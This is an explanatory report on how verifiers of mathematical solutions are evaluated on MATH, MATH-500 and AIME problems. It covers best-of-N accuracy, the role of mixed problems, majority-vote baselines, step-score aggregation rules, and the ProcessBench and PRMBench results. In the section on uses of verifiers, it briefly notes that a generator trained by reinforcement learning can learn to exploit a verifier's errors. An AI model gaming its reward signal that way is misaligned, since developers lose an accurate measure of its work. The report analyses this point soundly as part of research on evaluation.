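# Comparing verifiers of mathematical solutions on MATH and AIME problems: what the scores measure, how small test sets mislead, and how training overlap distorts results

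## Background: verifiers, the MATH problems and the AIME problems

A verifier is a model that judges whether a proposed solution to a problem is right. Researchers often test verifiers on competition mathematics because each problem has a known answer that they can use to check the verifier's judgments. These tests often use two public collections: MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems released in 2021, and problems from recent years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high school students in the United States.

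In the first problem of the first 2025 AIME paper, for example, the solver must find the sum of all whole-number bases b greater than 9 for which the number written 17 in base b divides the number written 97 in base b. In ordinary notation, b + 7 must divide 9b + 7. Suppose a language model writes two candidate solutions.

- **Candidate A** rewrites 9b + 7 as 9(b + 7) − 56, as do the worked solutions on Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 1*, a page of a public wiki. So b + 7 must divide 56. Since b is greater than 9, only 28 and 56 remain, which gives b = 21 or b = 49. The sum is 70.
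- **Candidate B** makes a slip and rewrites 9b + 7 as 9(b + 7) − 63. Now b + 7 must divide 63, only 21 and 63 remain, and b = 14 or b = 56. The sum is again 70.

The correct answer is 70, and both candidates reach it. But neither of B's bases works. In base 14, for example, the two numbers are 21 and 133, and 21 does not divide 133. A verifier receives the problem and one candidate, without the correct answer, and has to estimate whether the candidate is right. A good verifier would accept A and reject B.

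An answer checker, which can be a program or a model, has an easier task because it receives the correct answer and only has to compare the candidate's final answer with it. Given the answer 70, it would accept both A and B. It would reject a third candidate that omitted the condition on b, added 1, 7, 21 and 49, and answered 78.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reference-free from reference-based systems by their inputs. A reference-free system computes a score R(q, r) from the question q and the response r, while a reference-based system computes R(q, g, r), where g is the known correct answer. The benchmark pairs each of 1,000 reasoning questions with one right and one wrong response, so guessing would score 50%. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, judged 90.0% of the responses correctly with the reference answer and 74.0% without it. The literature uses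 the word "verifier" loosely, and Yan and colleagues apply it to models that are given the reference answer. In this report, it always means a model that is not given that answer.

### Kinds of verifier

The generator is the model that writes candidate solutions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI described an early method for training a verifier. They briefly trained a generator on grade-school word problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict that label from the problem and the solution.

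A verifier of this type is called an outcome reward model. It learns from one label per solution and gives the whole solution one score. A reward model is any model whose scores can serve as a training signal for another model. The labels are easy to produce because an answer checker can assign them, but Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in them. Some solutions reach the right answer by bad reasoning, as Candidate B does, and the verifier learns from them as correct examples.

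A process reward model scores each step instead. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people mark the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake, and trained a model to predict the marks. To rank whole solutions they needed a single number for each, and they took the probability that every step is correct:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

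where pᵢ is the model's probability that step i is correct. A ten-step solution with a probability of 0.98 at every step scores about 0.82. If one of those steps falls to 0.30, the score drops to 0.25, so a single bad step can sink a solution. On candidate B, a good process reward model would give a low probability to the line with the 63. Multiplying also costs long solutions something, as Lightman and colleagues note: twenty steps at 0.98 come to only 0.67.

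Both of these kinds usually return only numbers. A generative verifier is a language model that writes a critique of the solution before judging it. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained a model to check a solution line by line and then answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes". Because any one critique can contain mistakes, they sampled 32 per solution and averaged the scores. Researchers can also prompt an existing language model to check solutions without training it for the task, an approach known as LLM-as-a-judge. Zhang and colleagues found that their trained verifiers did better.

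One of their examples from MATH shows the difference a critique can make. The task is to write the line through (8, −1) with slope 3/2 in the form y = mx + b. The candidate solution sets up the right expression, −1 + 3(x − 8)/2, but simplifies it wrongly and gets b = −23/2 instead of −13. A verifier that only scores gave this solution 0.827. The generative verifier redid the simplification, found the mismatch, and gave an average score of 0.438, which would reject the solution at a threshold of 0.5, but not confidently. Neither verifier had trained on anything harder than grade-school problems.

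In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a verifier that is both generative and step-by-step. It generates long reasoning about each step in turn, then labels that step correct or incorrect. In one example, the solution states that cutting a small cube from the corner of a block leaves the surface area unchanged. The verifier first generates doubts about this claim, then works out that the cut removes three faces and exposes three new ones, and labels the step correct.

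Verifiers are still unreliable. Lightman and colleagues print several wrong solutions that their best process reward model accepted. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that both bags end up with the same contents. Every sentence of the solution reads plausibly, but it counts five favourable outcomes out of 30 and answers 1/6. It overlooks that Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and that returning either one makes the bags match, so the correct answer is 1/3.

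### What verifiers are for

The most direct use of a verifier is to choose among candidate solutions. A generator that fails on its first attempt may succeed on its tenth, and a verifier can pick which attempt to keep. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each test problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest. Most comparisons of verifiers on MATH and AIME use this method or a similar one.

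Verifiers can also supply the reward when developers train a generator by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If the training problems come with correct answers, an answer checker can supply the reward instead. Yan and colleagues describe such reference-based rewards as a standard part of training reasoning models, and give DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, as one example. A verifier in the strict sense is needed when there is no reference answer, or when the developers care about the reasoning as well as the result. Its errors do more harm in training than in choosing among candidate solutions, because the generator can learn to exploit them.

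The third use is to help people oversee work that they cannot easily check themselves. Lightman and colleagues observe that most MATH problems have answers that are easy to check, but expect this to change in more complex domains. If a verifier flags a particular step, a human reviewer can start there. Researchers can study this kind of oversight in mathematics by withholding the answer from the verifier but keeping it themselves, so they can see when the verifier goes wrong. A comparison on MATH or AIME cannot show how far success on school competitions carries over to work without an answer key.

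### MATH and MATH-500

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high school competitions and split them into 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The sources include the AIME and the two contests through which students qualify for it, the AMC 10 and AMC 12. The problems cover seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra and precalculus. Each problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. The first few questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger students, are often level 1, and AIME problems are level 5.

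Every MATH problem comes with a step-by-step solution that ends in a short final answer inside a box. The box lets a program find the answer and compare it with the known one. Because answers can be fractions, expressions with roots, matrices or polynomials, Hendrycks and colleagues fixed rules for how answers are written and which differences to ignore. For instance, their program treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal and accepts the factors of a polynomial in any order.

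MATH was hard for language models when it appeared, and those that Hendrycks and colleagues tried solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the problems. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) lists MATH among the benchmarks that recent models had largely saturated. This is less of a problem for work on verifiers, because researchers can choose a weak model to generate the solutions. Khalifa and colleagues, for example, used a Llama model with three billion parameters to write solutions to MATH problems.

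Few comparisons of verifiers use all 5,000 test problems. The usual test set is MATH-500, a subset that Lightman and colleagues created while collecting PRM800K, a dataset of human labels on solution steps. They were labelling many solutions to the same 7,500 training problems and worried about overfitting to them, so they moved 4,500 test problems into the training set and kept the remaining 500 for evaluation. They picked the 500 uniformly at random and showed that the mix of subjects and difficulty levels resembles that of the full test set. They did not base the size of the set on a calculation of how many problems a fair comparison needs. Other groups, including Zhang and colleagues, then adopted the same 500.

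### AIME

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs the AIME for students who did well on the AMC 10 or AMC 12. Students have three hours to answer 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Each correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit and no penalty for a wrong answer, according to Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems*. Students who qualify find the exam hard, and average scores in 2025 were a little over 6 out of 15.

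The AIME has had two exams a year, AIME I on the main date and AIME II for students who cannot attend it. By "AIME 2024" or "AIME 2025", researchers mean the 30 problems from both of that year's exams. In August 2026 the MAA announced that the 2027 contest will have no AIME II, which would leave 15 new problems a year.

AIME answers are easy to mark automatically because a checker only has to compare two whole numbers, without the rules MATH needs for fractions and polynomials. A blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. MATH contains AIME problems, but only from before its release in 2021, so recent AIME exams share a source with MATH without repeating its questions.

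New AIME papers become public quickly. The forum user zhoujef000 (2025) posted the problem about number bases for discussion in *basic nt* on 7 February 2025, and it had 39 replies by late April. The 2026 AIME I took place on 5 February, and the education company Areteem published all the answers in *2026 AIME I Answer Key Released* (2026) as soon as students were free to discuss the paper. By 18 March, less than six weeks after that sitting, the two 2026 papers were available as a ready-made test for language models, Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026).

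### What "open" means

Anyone can read the MATH and AIME problems and their answers, and often full worked solutions too. The wiki page for the number-base problem, for example, has four written solutions and links to several videos. But the MAA holds the copyright to the AIME problems, and some sites, such as LIVE by Po-Shen Loh on its page *2025 AIME I Problem 1*, state that they publish them with the MAA's permission.

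Public problems appeal to researchers because anyone can repeat a test at little cost and without asking for access. Balunovic and colleagues contrast them with private benchmarks such as FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers keep problems secret so that models cannot train on them. Outsiders cannot check results on these benchmarks, and the owners may grant access to some developers and not to others. Private benchmarks are also expensive to make. Humanity's Last Exam needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributors. However, public problems can end up in training data, along with their answers and solutions.

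### Problem sets and solution pools

Neither collection contains labeled right and wrong attempts, which a test of verifiers needs most. MATH has one correct solution per problem, and the AIME test set from Inspect Evals has only a whole-number answer per problem. To compare verifiers, researchers must first make a solution pool by choosing a generator, sampling a number of solutions to each problem, and marking them, nearly always with an answer checker. Every verifier must then judge the same solutions, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, or differences between pools will look like differences between verifiers.

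Pools vary widely in size. Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions to each of their 500 problems, or 930,000 in total. Balunovic and colleagues sample and publish four responses per problem from each model they evaluate, or 120 per model for one year's AIME. Other researchers could start a pool with these responses.

How useful a problem is for comparing verifiers also depends on the generator and the number of samples. Lightman and colleagues give the example of simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which their generator, a version of GPT-4, solved in about 0.1% of attempts. A pool of 1,860 attempts would contain about two correct solutions, and a good verifier could pick one of them. A pool of 32 attempts would contain none about 97% of the time, and every verifier would then fail. The same generator correctly answered a question about the average mark of a class of 30 in 93.5% of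 attempts, so even a verifier that picks at random would usually succeed on it.

"MATH-500" specifies a set of problems but leaves most of the test open, including which solutions the verifier ranks and how many. Lightman and colleagues ranked up to 1,860 solutions per problem from a GPT-4 model, while Zhang and colleagues ranked 32. Khalifa and colleagues generated new solutions to 100 of the 500 problems. Scores from these papers are therefore not directly comparable.

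## Choosing among candidate solutions: what best-of-N accuracy measures

To compare verifiers by the solutions they choose, researchers follow four steps:

1. The generator writes N candidate solutions to every problem.
2. The verifier gives each candidate a score.
3. For each problem, the researchers keep the candidate with the highest score.
4. An answer checker marks that candidate's final answer.

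Best-of-N accuracy is the share of problems for which the solution chosen from N candidates has the correct final answer. With eight candidates per problem, it is called best-of-8 accuracy.

Suppose a generator writes eight solutions to the number-base problem from the 2025 AIME, and five of them reach the correct answer, 70. The verifier succeeds if it gives its highest score to any of those five. The size of that score and the order of the other seven solutions don't matter. A verifier that gave every wrong solution 0.95 and every right one 0.96 would get the best possible result, but it would be little use to someone deciding whether to trust a single solution. The verifier also succeeds if it chooses a solution that reaches 70 by wrong steps.

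### Turning step scores into one score

Common ways to combine a process reward model's step scores into a single score for a solution include multiplying them, taking the lowest, and taking the last.

These rules for combining step scores can pick different solutions. Suppose solution X has twelve steps, each with a score of 0.95, and solution Y has four steps with scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.70 and 0.99. The product is 0.54 for X and 0.68 for Y, so multiplying favours Y. The minimum is 0.95 for X and 0.70 for Y, which favours X. Using only the last step's score favours Y again, by 0.99 to 0.95, because it ignores the low score on Y's third step.

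Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that the right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. If people labelled the training steps as right or wrong, a score estimates the chance that the step is correct, and a product or minimum is reasonable. But many developers avoid the cost of human labels by having a model continue each solution from a given step, perhaps eight times, and recording whether the continuations reach the known answer. A verifier trained on these labels estimates the chance of finishing correctly from that step. Its last score already takes the whole solution into account, so multiplying all the scores would count the same risk of failure repeatedly.

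The Qwen team trained two verifiers from the same seven-billion-parameter model to compare the two kinds of label. One learned from the human labels in PRM800K and the other from Math-Shepherd, a public dataset with labels from continuations. Both then chose among the same eight candidates per MATH problem:

| Rule | Human labels (PRM800K) | Continuation labels (Math-Shepherd) |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 86.9% | 86.5% |
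| Minimum | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Last step | 86.3% | 87.7% |

The verifier with human labels is 0.4 points ahead under the product rule and 1.4 points behind under the last-step rule. Applying one rule to every verifier may therefore unintentionally favour some of them. But the rule made little difference to Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, an older verifier trained on continuation labels, which scored between 85.2% and 85.4% under every rule the team used.

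Lightman and colleagues found only small differences for their own process reward model, which scored 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, a gap of three problems out of 500. Those scores counted steps that their labellers had marked neutral as positive. When they counted neutral steps as negative, the minimum came out slightly ahead, at 77.8% against 77.4%. A fair comparison would require choosing the rule for each verifier on separate problems, since trying several rules on the test problems and reporting the best one inflates the verifier's score.

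Researchers who prompt a language model to act as the verifier face a similar choice. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen tried two methods with QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, on the same candidate solutions to MATH problems. Accuracy was 86.0% when the model judged the steps of each candidate separately and the team kept the candidate with the highest share of correct steps. It was 89.2% when the model compared candidates two at a time in a knockout tournament.

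### Why only mixed problems count

Once the solution pool is fixed, the verifier has no influence on many of the problems. If all N candidates for a problem are right, any choice succeeds. If all are wrong, any choice fails. The verifier's choice matters only on a mixed problem, which has both right and wrong candidates. This gives a simple formula:

best-of-N accuracy = R + M × s

Here R is the share of problems whose candidates are all right, M is the share of mixed problems, and s is the verifier's success rate on the mixed problems. The worst possible verifier scores R and a perfect one scores R + M, which is also called pass@N, the share of problems with at least one right candidate.

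Suppose a test set has 30 problems, as many as one year's AIME, and the candidate solutions are all wrong on 9 problems, all right on 9, and mixed on 12. A verifier that picks a correct solution on half of the mixed problems gets 9 + 6 = 15 right, or 50%. One that does so on three quarters of them gets 9 + 9 = 18 right, or 60%. The maximum is 9 + 12 = 21 right, or 70%.

So a difference of 25 points in the verifiers' success on mixed problems shrinks to 10 points in the published score. In general, the gap between two verifiers on the same pool is

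M × (s₁ − s₂)

If only 3 of the 30 problems were mixed, the same 25-point difference in success would change best-of-N accuracy by only 2.5 points, which is less than one problem. Two verifiers of very different quality could then easily tie.

The success rate s also needs to be compared with the success rate of random choice, which depends on the pool. If two of the eight candidates are right on each mixed problem, a random choice succeeds 25% of the time, and 50% is a good result. But 50% is worse than random if six of the eight are right, because a random choice then succeeds 75% of the time. Across the whole test set, picking at random gives, on average, the same accuracy as letting the generator answer once.

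### How many problems are mixed

The number of mixed problems depends on the generator and on N. Suppose the generator solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All N candidates are right with probability p^N and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, so the problem is mixed with probability

1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

The table shows what to expect from 30 problems with eight candidates each, if p is the same for every problem.

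| p | All right | Mixed | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0 | 17.1 | 12.9 |
| 0.50 | 0.1 | 29.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.90 | 12.9 | 17.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.99 | 27.7 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| 0.999 | 29.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

If the generator is right half the time, nearly every problem has both right and wrong candidates and so tests the verifier. At p = 0.99, only about two of the 30 problems are mixed like this. Even those are usually easy, because most have seven right candidates and one wrong one. Picking at random on mixed problems would be right about 87% of the time.

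Sampling more candidates does not solve this. With 64 candidates and p = 0.99, about 14 of the 30 problems would be mixed, but most of those would have only one wrong candidate. A random choice would still be right 99% of the time, so a perfect verifier could gain only about a third of a problem in 30. The more useful quantity is the headroom, the gap between pass@N and the accuracy achievable without a verifier.

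Problems differ in difficulty, so a generator's average score does not determine how many problems are mixed, meaning they have both correct and incorrect candidates. For example, two generators could both average 50% on a 30-problem AIME set. One has an even chance of solving each problem, so almost all of its problems are mixed. The other always solves the first 15 and never solves the last 15, so it has no mixed problems.

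### AIME when the generator solves everything

Some models have now reached the strong end of that table. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists results that MathArena had published by 18 September 2026, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both on high reasoning settings, scored 100% on AIME 2026. MathArena averages over repeated attempts at each problem, so a score of 100% means every attempt was right. In a pool made from those attempts, R is 100% and M is zero, so every verifier would score 100%, including one that picked at random or always preferred the worst-looking solution.

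Using a slightly weaker generator makes little difference. Doroshenko (2026), in the newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 99.17% on the same problems. With four attempts at each of the 30 problems, that is 119 right out of 120. Such a pool has only one problem with both right and wrong candidates, and three of its four candidates are right.

The organisers of these tests have drawn similar conclusions. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Benchmarks*, the paper on MathArena's expansion, that AIME and similar contests no longer help to distinguish frontier models and are now useful mainly for testing smaller models and new methods. The evaluation company Vals AI has stopped running new models on its AIME test, which combines the 2024 and 2025 problems.

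As with MATH, researchers can use a weaker generator, and many are available. In the final version of Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard, from April 2026, 62 of the 96 entries scored between 10% and 90%. One version of GPT-4o averaged 11.88% over eight runs, and a version of DeepSeek V3 averaged 52.20%.

Strong but unreliable generators are useful too. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported that GPT-5 had an accuracy of 69% on four of the hardest AIME problems, although it solved each of them at least once in four attempts. That accuracy corresponds to 11 correct attempts out of 16. The five wrong attempts must be spread over at least two problems, since no problem had more than three. A perfect verifier could have raised the score on these four problems to 100%.

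Zhang and colleagues at Qwen tested verifiers on AIME 2024 using a weak generator. They sampled 64 solutions to each of the 30 problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small open model specialised in mathematics. At least one solution was right on 15 problems, and the verifiers chose a right solution on between 3 and 11. Any verifier succeeds on a problem where all 64 solutions are right, and the lowest-scoring verifiers succeeded on only 3, so at least 12 problems had both right and wrong solutions. These mixed problems test how well a verifier chooses, but there are so few that luck can change the scores a lot.

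The drawback of a weak generator is that it tests verifiers on a weak model's mistakes. A verifier for a frontier model mostly has to find the one flawed step in an otherwise expert solution, which is a different task from catching a small model's arithmetic slips.

### Why majority vote is the baseline

The simplest way to choose among candidates without a verifier is majority vote, which returns the most common final answer. It tends to work because correct solutions agree on the answer, while incorrect ones often give different answers. Suppose the correct answer is 70. If three of eight candidates give 70 and the other five give five different answers, the vote returns 70 even though most of the candidates are wrong.

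Majority vote needs no training and almost no computation beyond sampling the solutions, which a verifier also requires. When the task is to choose an answer, a verifier that cannot beat majority vote adds computation without any benefit. Comparing a verifier with a single attempt by the generator overstates the verifier's benefit. In one of the Qwen team's experiments on MATH, a single attempt by a general-purpose generator scored 74.0%, a majority vote over eight attempts scored 80.3%, and an outcome reward model choosing among eight scored 84.2%. The verifier appears to add 10.2 points, but voting alone accounts for 6.3 of them.

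The same formula gives the accuracy of majority voting. Like a verifier, voting always succeeds when all candidates are right and always fails when all are wrong, so a verifier can do better only on problems with both right and wrong candidates, mainly those where the right answer is in the minority.

In an example from Lightman and colleagues, the task is to find the one odd number t between 0 and 23 for which t(t + 2) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. The answer is 17, since 17 × 19 = 323 = 14 × 23 + 1. Their generator found it in only 5.8% of attempts. If all the wrong attempts named one of the other ten odd numbers in the range, at least one of those numbers received more than 9% of the votes and beat 17. The process reward model nevertheless gave its highest score to a correct solution. Lightman and colleagues picked this case by hand, so it shows that a verifier can pick out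 a rare correct answer but not how often it does.

A vote goes wrong only if many candidates share the same wrong answer, but one convincing wrong solution is enough to mislead a verifier, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one. Lightman and colleagues saw this effect in their outcome reward model when they divided their problems into five groups by difficulty. On the easiest group, the model's accuracy fell slightly as the number of candidates grew. The process reward model did not show this decline.

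The strength of the majority-vote baseline also varies with the test. On 45 problems from an Advanced Placement calculus exam, with 100 candidates per problem, majority vote scored 80.0% and the outcome reward model scored 68.9%. On 84 problems from the AMC 10 and AMC 12, majority vote scored 32.8%, compared with 49.1% for the outcome reward model. The process reward model beat both methods on both sets of problems.

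### Results on MATH

In the best-known result of this kind, from 2023, Lightman and colleagues had each method choose among all 1,860 of their candidates per problem on MATH-500. Their process reward model got 391 of the 500 problems right (78.2%), their outcome reward model 362 (72.4%), and majority vote 348 (69.6%). The process reward model was ahead at every pool size they tried, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. Weighting each vote by the verifier's score did not noticeably improve the result.

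This comparison does not isolate the effect of step-by-step labels, because the two verifiers were trained on different solutions. The human step labels were mostly for wrong solutions that an earlier verifier had scored highly. The outcome reward model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random from the generator. Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment with smaller models, in which the verifiers were trained on identical solutions and only the labels differed. Their large process reward model supplied the labels instead of humans. Step labels again gave the best results, whatever the size of the training set, which makes it much more likely that the labels themselves improve results.

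In January 2025, the Qwen team surpassed 78.2%, reporting 84.2% on the same 500 problems from majority vote alone, using a seven-billion-parameter generator and 64 candidates instead of 1,860. Better generators have raised the baseline and left verifiers less room to improve on it.

The main table in the Qwen paper compares twelve verifiers that chose among the same eight solutions to each MATH problem, sampled from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Every process reward model used the product rule.

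| Method | Accuracy on MATH | Compared with majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling (pass@8) | 92.0% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 88.7% | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 88.5% | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 88.0% | +0.9 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 87.3% | +0.2 |
| **Majority vote** | **87.1%** | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 86.9% | −0.2 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 86.7% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 86.5% | −0.6 |
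| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 86.3% | −0.8 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 86.1% | −1.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 85.4% | −1.7 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 83.4% | −3.7 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 83.0% | −4.1 |

Eight of the twelve verifiers did worse than counting votes. The best one closed about a third of the gap between the vote and the ceiling. An outcome reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, came within 0.2 points of the best verifier, so the large advantage of process reward models in the 2023 result does not appear here. The top three verifiers and the generator all come from Qwen, so verifiers from other developers might do relatively better on solutions from another model family.

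The paper does not give the share of mixed problems, but its other results set a minimum. With the last-step rule, EurusPRM-Stage1 scored only 79.7% on the same candidates. Every method succeeds when all the candidates are right, so all the candidates can be right on at most 79.7% of the problems. The ceiling is 92.0%, so at least 12.3% of the problems are mixed. Majority vote therefore succeeded on at least 60% of the mixed problems and the best verifier on at least 73%, and the gap between them is at most 13 points. Even 13 points would be a modest advantage for a verifier with 72 billion parameters over a method that only counts answers, but it is much larger than the 1.6 points in the table.

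Whether a verifier beats majority vote can also depend on which model generated the solutions. The Qwen team repeated the test with a generator ten times larger, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. On MATH, their seven-billion-parameter verifier still beat majority vote by 1.0 points. But averaged over their seven benchmarks, it went from 1.4 points above the vote with the small generator to 0.3 points below it with the large one. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that a small verifier struggles to supervise a much larger model.

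## Judging steps and whole solutions: why another measure gives another order

Best-of-N accuracy depends only on which candidate gets the highest score. To test whether a verifier can judge a single solution, researchers need labeled solutions. They give the verifier one solution at a time, and it must either accept or reject the solution or, in a more demanding version, identify the first wrong step.

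Whoever builds such a test has to decide what counts as a correct solution. An answer checker would label Candidate B from the number-base problem correct because it reached 70, but a person who read the steps would notice the mistake and label it incorrect. Solutions like B explain much of the disagreement between tests of verifiers.

### Two rates and the F1 score

Two rates describe how a verifier handles labelled solutions:

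acceptance rate = right solutions accepted ÷ all right solutions

rejection rate = wrong solutions rejected ÷ all wrong solutions

A verifier that returns a score also needs a threshold above which a solution is accepted. Raising the threshold rejects more wrong solutions but also more correct ones.

Plain accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct, blends the two rates in proportions set by the pool. If a share q of the solutions is right, then

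accuracy = q × acceptance rate + (1 − q) × rejection rate

In a pool of 900 right and 100 wrong solutions, a verifier that accepts everything without checking has an accuracy of 90%. A verifier that does check, accepting 85% of the right solutions and rejecting 80% of the wrong ones, makes 765 + 80 = 845 correct judgments, for an accuracy of only 84.5%.

*ProcessBench*, a test of error-finding by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at Qwen, avoids this problem by using a harmonic mean:

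F1 = 2 × e × c ÷ (e + c)

Here c is the accuracy on correct solutions, and e is the accuracy on flawed ones. On a flawed solution the verifier must name the exact step where the first error occurs, so e is stricter than a rejection rate. A verifier that rejects the solution but blames the wrong step gets no credit. (In most of statistics, F1 combines two other quantities, precision and recall.)

Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, the verifier trained on human labels, has e = 48.0 and c = 90.1 on the MATH part of the test. The harmonic mean is 2 × 48.0 × 90.1 ÷ 138.1 = 62.6, while an ordinary average would be 69.1. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower number, and it is zero for a verifier that accepts everything or rejects everything.

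The choice of measure can change which verifier looks better. Zheng and colleagues also prompted Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model built to solve problems, to look for errors. It scored 14.8 on flawed solutions and 96.8 on correct ones, for an F1 of 25.7. In a pool where nine in ten solutions were correct, it would have a plain accuracy of 88.6%, compared with 85.9% for the verifier trained on human labels, even though it misses about 85% of the errors.

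### ProcessBench

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions to problems from four test sets: 400 from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 1,000 each from MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. For each test set, half of the solutions have the correct final answer.

People with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the first error in each solution, using the reference solution for help. Three people read each one, and if they disagreed, up to two more read it until three gave the same verdict. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions on which three people never agreed, about 30% of the total, so the test probably lacks some of the hardest cases.

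One of the MATH problems asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The right answer is 152. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a sign change, to get cos(−28°). The next step uses the true rule cos(−θ) = cos θ to get cos 28°, so it is valid but starts from a false result. People could argue over whether to call such a step correct, which is why ProcessBench requires verifiers to find only the first error.

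The table combines results from Zheng and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues at Qwen, and *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). The GPRM verifier was trained to read the later steps of a solution before judging an earlier one.

| Verifier | Flawed (MATH part) | Correct (MATH part) | F1 (MATH part) | Average F1, four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 83.5 | 95.1 | 88.9 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 74.2 | 88.2 | 80.6 | 78.3 |
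| GPRM-14B | 72.2 | 88.0 | 79.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68.0 | 90.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 78.1 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 54.4 | 76.6 | 63.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 48.0 | 90.1 | 62.6 | 56.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 43.8 | 69.2 | 53.6 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 39.7 | 58.1 | 47.2 | 38.9 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 18.0 | 82.0 | 29.5 | 31.5 |

Scores fall as the problems get harder, and much more for some verifiers than for others. Skywork-PRM-7B drops from 70.8 on GSM8K to 21.0 on Omni-MATH, while o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, drops from 93.2 to 82.4.

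The lowest scores are hard to distinguish from guessing. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) estimates that a method using only a step's position could find the first error in about 19% of flawed solutions in the MATH part. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B found the first error in 18.0%, although its task was harder because it also had to determine whether each solution contained an error.

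The score also depends on the number of critiques per solution. QwQ-32B-Preview's 78.7 on the MATH part comes from a majority vote over eight critiques of each solution. With one critique per solution, it scored 56.3, below the much smaller verifier trained on human labels.

GPRM's score of 75.8, from November 2026, is among the newest results. It is 12.1 points below o1-mini and 2.5 below Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a verifier from January 2025 with about five times as many parameters. It is unclear how much better today's strongest models would do. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), which compiles published scores, has no ProcessBench entry for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

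### PRMBench

The errors in ProcessBench are ones that models made on their own. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) planted errors to test for particular kinds. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to include a given type of mistake, such as a contradiction between steps, a missing condition, or a false statement made with great confidence. PRMBench has 6,216 items in nine categories, with an average of 13.4 steps per item, of which 2.1 are wrong. One small category contains only correct solutions, to test whether a verifier accepts different routes to the same answer. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and judged over 92% of the changes to be correct and reasonable.

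Here, a verifier must label every step, and its score is a weighted average of two F1 scores, one for right steps and one for wrong steps. Random labels score 50, and people scored 83.8. The best models in the original test, o1-mini and an experimental Gemini 2.0 reasoning model, reached 68.8, though o1-mini was tested on only a sample of 394 items.

Many verifiers accept far too many wrong steps. ReasonEval-7B, an open process reward model, labelled 95.5% of the right steps correctly but only 21.2% of the wrong ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes retraining aimed at this fault, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's score on PRMBench from 65.5 to 67.2. GPRM-14B scores 74.6. Its training included examples from PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's solutions, but the stage that used them added only 1.0 points to a smaller version's score.

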